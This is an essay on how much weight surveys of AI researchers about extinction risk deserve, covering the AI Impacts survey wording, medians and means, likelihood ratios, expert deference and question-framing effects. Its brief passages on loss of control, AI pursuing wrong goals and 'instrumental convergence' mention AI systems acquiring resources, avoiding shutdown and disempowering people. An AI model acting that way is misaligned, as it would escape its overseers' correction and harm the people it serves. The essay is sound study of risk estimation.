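# How Much Weight to Give Surveys of AI Researchers on Human Extinction

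## What the surveys asked and what AI researchers answered

Since the early 2010s, several research teams have polled people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about whether advanced AI might cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. The best known poll is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In all three rounds with published results, the median answer to a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5%. Campaigners and journalists quote that number as the AI field's own estimate of the danger. Critics reply that it is a guess about something nobody knows how to estimate. People often argue about the number without referring to the questionnaire, and several common claims about it are wrong, or at least imprecise, given what AI Impacts asked and how the answers were distributed.

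The 5% is a subjective probability, a number stating how strongly a person believes that something will happen. An insurer can measure how often houses catch fire, but there is no set of civilisations that built advanced AI in which to count how many died out. A researcher who answers 5% expects the event about as strongly as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. Two well-informed people can hold very different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic error.

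Expert elicitation uses structured methods to get such judgements from specialists where data are lacking. Safety engineers, for example, use it for accidents too rare to estimate from past records. In its fuller forms, the organisers choose a small panel, train its members to state probabilities, and have them explain their reasons to one another. In the AI Impacts survey, a much lighter version, thousands of researchers each fill in an online form alone in about sixteen minutes.

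Two summaries of the thousands of answers recur throughout the debate. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. If the highest answer changes from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.2% and the median stays at 5%.

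### The forerunners

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists that asked, among other things, about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

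That poll is known today largely because *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) cites it as background to a newer survey. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The mean probability of that worst outcome varied widely between the groups.

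| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

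The overall 18% reflects who was surveyed more than what the field as a whole believes. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller, alone or with Bostrom. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work and mostly had no connection with the organisers, gave estimates less than half the overall figure. But those two groups, with 26 and 29 answers, are too small to provide strong evidence on their own.

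### Whom AI Impacts invited

AI Impacts reused the five-outcome question almost word for word, but it invited people who had recently published at leading AI research venues instead of approaching particular groups. The main venues in AI are annual conferences that review papers before accepting them, and the early survey rounds drew on two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML.

In the 2016 round, 259 people answered the survey's main question about when machines would match humans at every task. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts wrote to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 (a different survey took the other half), and 738 people took part. For the third round, in October 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and one journal, JMLR, and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. It found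 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and offered $50 for taking part. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the full account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team registered the 2023 analysis in advance and made the anonymised answers public. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the project, and both also fund work on reducing risks from AI. As far as the team knew, it was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation has since published a larger one, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, for which it asked more than 4,000 respondents an open question about what worried them most.

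To be invited as an "AI researcher", a person needed only one recent paper at one of the venues. They did not have to be senior or to have studied the risks of AI. Half the respondents in 2023 had spent five years or less in the area of AI where they had worked longest. When newspapers write "leading AI scientists", readers may picture the heads of laboratories, but the survey mostly reached the field's ordinary researchers, including doctoral students.

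### The four extinction questions

The 2023 questionnaire contained four questions about the probability of something like human extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their wording. The questions differ in ways that matter, so it helps to give each a name.

The *long-run question* comes from Müller and Bostrom. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", will exist at some point. This condition is stronger than the one in the 2012–13 poll, which only required machines to match a typical human in most professions. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

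The *general question* drops both the assumption and the list of outcomes. Respondents estimate how likely further progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The *loss-of-control question* uses the same phrase for the outcome but specifies one cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The *100-year question* repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced the 100-year question in 2023; the others were also in the 2022 survey.

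Every respondent got the long-run question. Near the end of the form, the software gave each person one of the other three at random: about half received the general question and about a quarter received each of the remaining two. Only 655 of 2,778 people answered the 100-year question because only about a quarter of respondents saw it, but some readers concluded that the rest had skipped it or abandoned the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the series, reports that 97% of respondents answered the long-run question and 95% answered one of the other three.

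Researchers were randomly assigned to see different versions, so the groups should hold similar views on average. A clear difference in their answers must therefore come from the wording.

The table below gives the 2023 results. The medians, numbers of answers and shares in the last column come from the journal article. The article shows the means for the last three questions only in a chart, so their exact values come from the January 2024 preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

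| Question (2023) | Median | Mean | Answers | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 2,704 | 38% |
| General: extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Loss of control: the same, through failure to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 | 51% |
| 100-year: the same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 | 41% |

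The medians are fairly close. The loss-of-control question has the highest figures, even though it describes only one of the routes that the general question covers.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Permanent disempowerment would include a future in which billions of people live on but no longer decide anything important, and "extremely bad" is broader still, with extinction only as an example. AI Impacts chose the broad phrase deliberately, to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some humans survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for literal extinction. Grace acknowledges this in the *FAQ* and suspects that the share may be low, because some respondents who wrote comments named other kinds of disaster, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those in conversation. It is therefore inaccurate to report that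 "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction". A correct sentence would say "extinction or something comparably bad" and, for the general question, leave the date open, since a catastrophe in 2700 counts as much as one in 2040.

### How the answers spread

Answers to the general question did not cluster around the median of 5%. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, by the definition of a median, and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% answered in between. If about forty of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of a lower number, the median would have been 10%, twice the figure the public has discussed for the past few years. On the loss-of-control question, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median was at least 10%.

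Many respondents gave answers well above the median. The interquartile range measures this spread. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, it is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up and the answer three quarters of the way up. For the general question, Grace and colleagues report a range of 19 percentage points. The lower end must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper end lies between 19% and 24%. A quarter of the respondents therefore put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at about one in five or higher. For the loss-of-control question the range is 29 points, so a quarter of that group answered 29% or more. Even on the long-run question, which drew the lowest mean of the four, one person in ten gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 25%.

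There is plenty at the other end too. On the long-run question 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance.

The 1,321 answers to the general question can be summarized accurately in very different ways. The median was 5%, the average was 16%, and nearly half of the researchers said at least 10%. Writers who want to alarm or reassure readers can each pick an accurate figure, but a reader who sees only one learns little about how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues emphasize the range in their abstract, reporting that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more, and the 5% figure is well known mostly because other people quote it on its own.

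The long-run question covered good outcomes as well as bad ones. On average, respondents gave a 23% probability to extremely good outcomes, 29% to outcomes good on balance, 21% to more or less neutral ones, 18% to outcomes bad on balance and 9% to extremely bad ones. About two thirds (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad. But nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Many researchers therefore expect AI to go well but also see a real chance of an extremely bad outcome, so they can't be sorted neatly into worried and unworried camps.

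The medians for the same five outcomes are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. Respondents were told to make their five numbers add up to 100%, so giving these answers would have broken the instruction. The "median researcher" of the headlines is a statistical construction that need not match the views of any respondent.

A median can also stay the same when the distribution of answers changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% on the long-run question fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. It is hard to say whether researchers became less worried in that year, because answers to the other questions hardly changed. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. Only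 149 and 162 people had answered those two questions in 2022, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. The one clear change on the long-run question was that the median for *extremely good* outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later rounds, so by this measure researchers became less hopeful while their level of worry stayed the same.

Some groups of researchers gave higher chances of catastrophe than others, but concern did not look confined to a small fringe in any group. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% each for Europe and North America. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. University and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. Researchers with long experience were slightly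 less concerned: 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance on the long-run question, compared with 58% of all respondents.

An earlier survey by a separate team found a median lower than 5%. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, using a similar list of five outcomes. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. That is less than half the 5% figure, although the two surveys drew on the same conferences and asked nearly the same question. The difference is only three percentage points, however, and both figures are far from zero.

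### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey for a fourth time in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote in the *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since. The newest published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the respondents had not seen any AI system released in the past three years.

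On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). This finding is about what researchers want done and cannot be converted into a probability of extinction, because a person may want a slower pace for other reasons, such as unemployment, surveillance, or a general sense that governments cannot keep up.

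The closest question in the AI Impacts series, from 2023, was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 people who answered, 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Stopping was not an option. Because the wording differed and the respondents may have too, the increase from 35% to more than half cannot be treated as a measured trend. Still, the increase is large, and it would be surprising if wording accounted for all of it.

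## How an opinion survey can be evidence about a risk

The answers that AI Impacts collected could support two claims, first that many researchers take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and second that the risk of such a catastrophe is high. A survey is direct evidence for the first claim, just as an opinion poll is for voting intentions. It is evidence for the second only if researchers' opinions have some connection with what will happen.

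Writers often slide from claims about what researchers think to claims about the danger itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 all attributed the 5% to what researchers think. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, did the same, but the article's opening sentence credited the number to the survey, as if the survey had measured the danger. The article later quoted the survey team's warning that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, is more cautious. It grants that nobody has access to an objective probability of catastrophe, and infers only that the scenarios deserve serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction", because knowledgeable people find them fairly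 likely.

### The argument in five premises

Few people would call a real 5% chance of extinction low, so the dispute is mostly about whether the number deserves belief. To get from "researchers say 5%" to "the risk is substantial", a person has to accept five things:

1. The answers report beliefs about the event that the question names.
2. The number a respondent gives expresses how strongly the respondent believes it will happen.
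3. The respondents represent the field.
4. The field has relevant predictive knowledge. Researchers know something that makes their opinions about catastrophe more accurate than guesses.
5. The summary number, such as the median, preserves that knowledge.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. The first fails if a respondent reads "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and thinks of mass unemployment. The second fails if a respondent types 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". The sections that follow test the premises, roughly in this order.

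The claim about researchers needs only the first three, and other answers in the 2023 survey support it without relying on probability estimates. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. They also described the alignment problem, which is that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of those who saw the description called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. In a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

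These answers support little more than "take seriously", though, and the field is not in a state of alarm. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey did not think that work on alignment was more valuable today than work on other AI problems. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers can consistently believe that the danger is real and that the public fears the wrong things.

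### How far a result should move a belief

The evidential weight of a survey result is how far it should move a reasonable person's belief in a claim. The likelihood ratio measures this weight as the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% before seeing any survey. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to this reader, the catastrophe is coming in 10. Suppose also that a survey of AI researchers would produce a result like the real one in 90% of the worlds where the catastrophe is coming and 10% of the worlds where it isn't, making the result nine times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. The result would then appear in 9 of the 10 catastrophe worlds and 99 of the 990 safe ones. A reader who has seen the result is in one of those 108 worlds,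 so the chance that the catastrophe is coming is now 9 in 108, or about 8.3%.

Now suppose the result would appear in 60% of the doomed worlds and 40% of the safe ones, a ratio of 1.5. It would then appear in 6 doomed worlds and 396 safe ones, so the reader's belief would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In general, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the first case, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99.

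| Belief before the survey | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the survey is as evidence and still reach very different estimates of the risk, because their estimates were very different beforehand. The ratios 9 and 1.5 are illustrations. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it is hard to see how anybody could.

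The calculation depends on whether researchers would have answered differently in a safer world, and it does not use the 5% they gave. Researchers can't see the future, so their answers can differ only because of something already visible. Perhaps, in the doomed worlds, the people who train AI systems notice that their methods of control keep failing in ways that more work does not fix. If their answers reflect this, the ratio could be well above 1. But if their answers come from films, press coverage or a habit of typing small round numbers, they will be the same in both kinds of world. The ratio is then 1, and the survey should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The fourth premise amounts to the claim that the ratio differs from 1. The other premises determine how much of that difference remains after the questionnaire and the arithmetic that follows it.

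The same result can also be a reason to worry less. A reader who starts at 20% might expect researchers to give a median well above 5% if AI were going to cause human extinction. For that reader, the ratio is below 1, so the survey lowers their estimate of the risk.

### Keynes on weight and probability

A likelihood ratio measures how far one piece of evidence shifts a belief, but not how much evidence the belief rests on in total. The economist John Maynard Keynes treated that total as a separate quantity, which he called the weight of an argument, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Every relevant piece of evidence adds weight, whichever way it points, while the probability rises or falls with the balance between the evidence for and against. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast of calm weather, which makes wind tomorrow less probable but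 adds to the evidence behind the estimate.

Keynes illustrated the difference with two urns. The first holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The proportion in the second is unknown, and any ball is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing white is one half for both, but the estimate for the first urn has more weight and is more stable. If someone draws ten white balls in a row, putting each one back, the estimate for the first urn stays at one half, while the second urn starts to look mostly white.

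An insurer's 5% estimate for a house fire is like the first urn, and a researcher's 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe is like the second. Both estimates express the same strength of belief, but a few years of experience with more capable systems could move the researcher's close to zero or above 50%. The low weight of the researcher's estimate does not show that it is too high or too low. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), Keynes later stressed that he did not mean "very improbable" by "very uncertain". People who infer that the chance must be tiny because nobody knows how to estimate it are mistaken, as are people who treat that ignorance as a reason for a high number.

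Keynes doubted that his distinction had much practical use. He could suggest only that when we know little but can learn more, it is often best to do so, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop. Katja Grace takes a similar view of her own survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks that urgent, dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers.

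### How laypeople can judge experts

Most readers can't estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, because they don't know what AI researchers know. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could be justified in trusting one expert over another, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and assessments by third parties, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

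Respondents to the AI Impacts survey mostly gave numbers without reasons. They do have credentials. A paper at a leading venue shows that reviewers found the author competent at AI research, but the reviewers were not judging whether the author could foresee what AI will do to civilisation. On bias, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. It is harder to tell which way AI researchers' interests might bias them, because most have careers that depend on the public welcoming AI, while a minority have funding because somebody thinks AI is dangerous.

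Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can often check a prediction that only a specialist could have made. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Predictions of human extinction can't build up such a record, so any record has to come from researchers' other predictions.

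Goldman's definition of an expert is also demanding. An expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, not just know a little more than a badly informed public. By this definition, there may be no experts on AI catastrophe, even among people with a reputation for it. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers anyone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and arguments, whether or not their conclusions are right. Many AI researchers may fall short even of that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. This idea is central to the case for worrying about extinction. Some of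 the others may have known the idea without knowing the term, but probably not most.

### How far to defer

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Adam Elga, 2006) addresses the next question, which is how to use an adviser's opinion once you have decided how good the adviser is. In the simplest case you defer completely, so if the weather forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, yours becomes 60% too. A reader who treated AI researchers this way would adopt their 5%. That is the same as giving the survey a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 if the reader starts at 1%, or about 0.2 if the reader starts at 20%.

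Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) adds that the standard rules for deferring to experts fail when the experts themselves are unsure whether they deserve deference. This problem applies to a researcher who answers 5% but regards the answer as a guess, if that researcher counts as an expert at all.

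Elga's rule for partial deference is to rate the adviser on grounds independent of the dispute and then stick to that rating. He imagines two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races but disagree about which horse won. Neither may favour their own verdict just because it is their own. If they could, each would become confident of being the better judge after enough disagreements, even if nobody had checked the results. Under this rule, neither a sceptic who finds the survey's answers too high nor a pessimist who finds them too low can dismiss the respondents as foolish for that reason alone.

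Elga explains why this often doesn't force everybody towards the experts' view. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so even with abortion set aside, Ann thinks Beth has poor judgement on questions of this sort. AI risk is similarly tied to questions about how capable machines will become, whether they will have goals of their own, and how well governments will react. Someone who thinks researchers are wrong about most of those questions has a reason to discount their 5% estimate that doesn't depend on the estimate itself. Elga leaves open how good AI researchers are at judging such things, and he calls the general problem of rating advisers huge, difficult and specific to each domain.

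### Whether it matters that there are thousands of them

If 99 people whose judgement you rate as highly as your own have independently reached a different answer, Elga thinks their answer should far outweigh yours. This depends heavily on their independence. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. Followers who agree only some of the time add nothing either, unless they are more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

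People's opinions can be dependent even when nobody copies anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions have in effect used one method once. AI researchers have read many of the same papers and, by October 2023, had seen the same widely signed public warnings. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how a prominent thinker's offhand 5% could become the respectable answer in a community as others anchor on or defer to it.

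Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that a person who checks a source before agreeing with it adds some evidence. A researcher who compares a famous warning with years of experience in training models before agreeing with it is doing more than repeating it. The wide spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey is also evidence that respondents weren't all simply copying one number. Although sceptical of all such estimates, titotal thinks wider surveys are useful because they reach beyond closed intellectual circles.

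The large sample is much better evidence of what researchers think than of how large the risk is. With 2,778 respondents, chance differences in who replied have little effect on the estimate of researchers' views. But if the whole field shares a mistake, surveying more of its members will make that estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

### The claim that nobody in the field is worried

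Grace defends the survey in a way that depends much less on how well the respondents can forecast. She concedes in the *FAQ* that there is little reason to think their forecasts are highly reliable. But she writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, but the survey shows that it is false. She made a similar point when the 2023 results came out. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) quotes her as calling it "an important signal" that most AI researchers don't find such an outcome "strongly implausible".

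We can be very confident that some AI researchers are worried. On the long-run question, a little over 1,000 people gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. Even if every researcher who did not reply thought there was no risk, those 1,000 would be more than one in twenty of everybody the invitation reached. The conclusion would be wrong only if respondents massively misunderstood the question.

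Calm among AI researchers would have been reassuring only if they would probably have noticed a real danger, which is a form of the fourth premise. A calm pilot reassures passengers because the pilot can read the instruments, but the calm or fear of other passengers is no evidence that the plane is safe or in danger. Without some such premise, the defence works only against an opponent who had been relying on the field's calm. That opponent has already assumed that researchers have insight and can't drop that assumption when their answers turn out differently. Someone who never thought researchers had any insight had no reassurance from them to lose.

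A weaker version of the fourth premise may be enough for Grace's purpose, namely that researchers who can't estimate a risk might still recognise a good reason for ruling it out. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without being able to predict which engines will sell. If there were a plain technical reason why AI could never cause a catastrophe, people who build AI would probably know it, and nearly all of them would have answered zero or close to it, but they didn't. Grace and colleagues conclude from the spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is certain or implausible.

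How much this should change someone's estimate depends on how much they had relied on the belief that researchers were unworried. A reader might think it 50% likely that the field has a sound reason for ruling out catastrophe, and put the risk at 2% if it has none. Their estimate starts at 1%, and doubles to 2% if the survey persuades them that there is no such reason. For a reader who was 90% sure of the reason, the estimate starts at 0.2% and rises tenfold. Both end at 2%, where they would have been if nobody had told them that researchers were unworried. On this defence, the survey can undo a false reassurance but can't raise anyone's estimate further. The 2% is the reader's own figure and doesn't depend on the survey's 5%.

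On the long-run question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and a sceptic could argue that some of them know a good reason not to worry that the others have missed. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, the opposite of what one would expect if they were less concerned because they understood the problem better. This may be because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, but even then the finding would not support the sceptic's argument.

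titotal's verdict on estimates of existential risk is that they are too uncertain to be informative and more likely to confuse people than to enlighten them. Grace's defence survives that verdict, because it uses only the fact that researchers have not ruled catastrophe out. The same fact is nearly enough for the conclusion in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the scenarios deserve serious attention. It is not enough to tell a risk of 5% from one of 0.1%, and for that the fourth premise has to hold in its full strength.

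## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The first premise is that answers report beliefs about the event the question names. It fails if respondents and readers have different events in mind. AI Impacts' main phrase, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", covers many possible futures, and respondents had to decide for themselves which of them it included.

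### What the phrase leaves open

"Disempowerment" is less clear than "extinction". Suppose machines do all the work and make all the important decisions, while people live comfortably on what the machines produce. One researcher may consider this severe disempowerment, and another may not. Similar futures appear as separate topics elsewhere in the questionnaire. According to Grace and colleagues, about half the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve. In one, automation leaves most people "economically powerless", and in another, AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in making decisions. Either might count as disempowerment if it lasted, but this isn't stated in the extinction questions.

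The word "causing" is also ambiguous. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, some respondents would count AI as the cause and others would blame the terrorists.

Katja Grace admits that the share meaning literal extinction is unclear and may be low, which matters for policy as well as for accurate headlines. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she adds that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. A government worried about extinction might start with engineered viruses, while one worried about disempowerment might limit which decisions it hands to machines, and neither could use the 5% to decide where to start.

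Grace and colleagues report that answers about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to answers about extinction or disempowerment, so most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined might have been of those two kinds. This doesn't show the split between the two, which AI Impacts could measure by asking a random group about extinction alone.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the AI could do and when. His criticism fits the general question. The loss-of-control question names a mechanism, though only broadly, and respondents who saw it gave higher estimates.

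### A part larger than the whole

The median answer was 10% on the question about catastrophe from losing control of AI and 5% on the question about catastrophe from AI in general. The first can't be more probable than the second, because the general question covers every loss-of-control catastrophe as well as others, such as a war that people deliberately fight with AI weapons. The 2022 round had produced the same two medians.

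Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the two random groups may have differed by chance. In 2023, 51% of one group and 47% of the other gave a probability of 10% or more. If researchers would answer both questions the same way, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The same question also drew higher answers in 2022, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, though that year's groups were small.

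The gap looks bigger than it is because people tended to answer in round numbers. Few answered between 5% and 10%, so those four percentage points were enough to double the median. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, differ by only about a fifth, though they are still in the wrong order.

Psychologists have an explanation for that. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. On their account, a person weighs the support that comes to mind for a hypothesis H against the support for its alternative A:

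judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a respondent has 1 unit of support for "AI advances cause a catastrophe" and 19 for "they don't". The judged probability of catastrophe is then 1/20, or 5%. If the respondent reads "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and thinks of arguments that the vaguer phrase did not bring to mind, support might rise to 2 units and the probability to 2/21, or about 10%.

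Tversky and Koehler use "unpacking" to mean spelling out what a hypothesis includes. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. This could happen because people take the mention of heart disease as a hint from the researcher. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though the researchers hadn't chosen the digits.

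Practical experience may not protect people from the effect. Thirty-two men with experience of planning searches estimated the probability that a fictional missing person had left the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than the others.

The theory has limits. It implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The survey result is also an extreme case of unpacking. Normally the parts, judged separately, add up to more than the whole, but here one part alone exceeded the whole.

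Still, the 100-year question fits the explanation. It also asks about only part of what the general question covers, but it adds a deadline rather than a cause, so it gives people no new story to think about. Both the mean and the share answering 10% or more were lower than on the general question, as logic would require.

Some respondents may have misread the loss-of-control question. Respondents were asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. A hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe, which is a different and probably larger number.

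AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that if a group puts at least 5% on catastrophe within 100 years, or through one particular cause, it must put at least 5% on catastrophe at any time and through any cause. By the same logic, though, the loss-of-control median implies a general risk of at least 10%, and the people asked about the general risk said 5%. Perhaps they would have given a higher number if reminded of loss of control, or perhaps the reminder inflated the other group's answers. Support theory doesn't determine which number is better. It also predicts that unpacking the alternative lowers a judged probability, so a question describing how engineers and governments might prevent a catastrophe, which AI Impacts has not tried, could have brought the answers down.

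### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The long-run question has a different weakness, which is that its answers may depend on how many outcomes it lists. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen show in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever events the questioner lists, which they call partition dependence. In their account, people typically start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

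Imagine two researchers, one who would put 1% on an extremely bad outcome after careful thought and one who would put 20% on it. Both start from the equal share and move only three quarters of the way to their considered view. (The three quarters is made up for the example.)

| Outcomes listed | Equal share | Answer if the considered view is 1% | Answer if the considered view is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
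| 2 | 50% | 13.25% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.75% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.25% | 17.5% |

The first researcher's answer on a five-item list is close to the well-known median, although they believe the real chance is a fifth of that. The second researcher's answer is right by coincidence. Partition dependence distorts small probabilities most, and here the small probability is that of extinction.

The actual answers are compatible with respondents being drawn somewhat toward an equal split among the listed outcomes. With five outcomes, an equal share is 20%, and the averages for four of them were 18%, 21%, 23% and 29%. Researchers who were truly unsure would also give such numbers. But the average for "extremely bad" was 9%, far below 20%, so the list alone can't have determined their answers.

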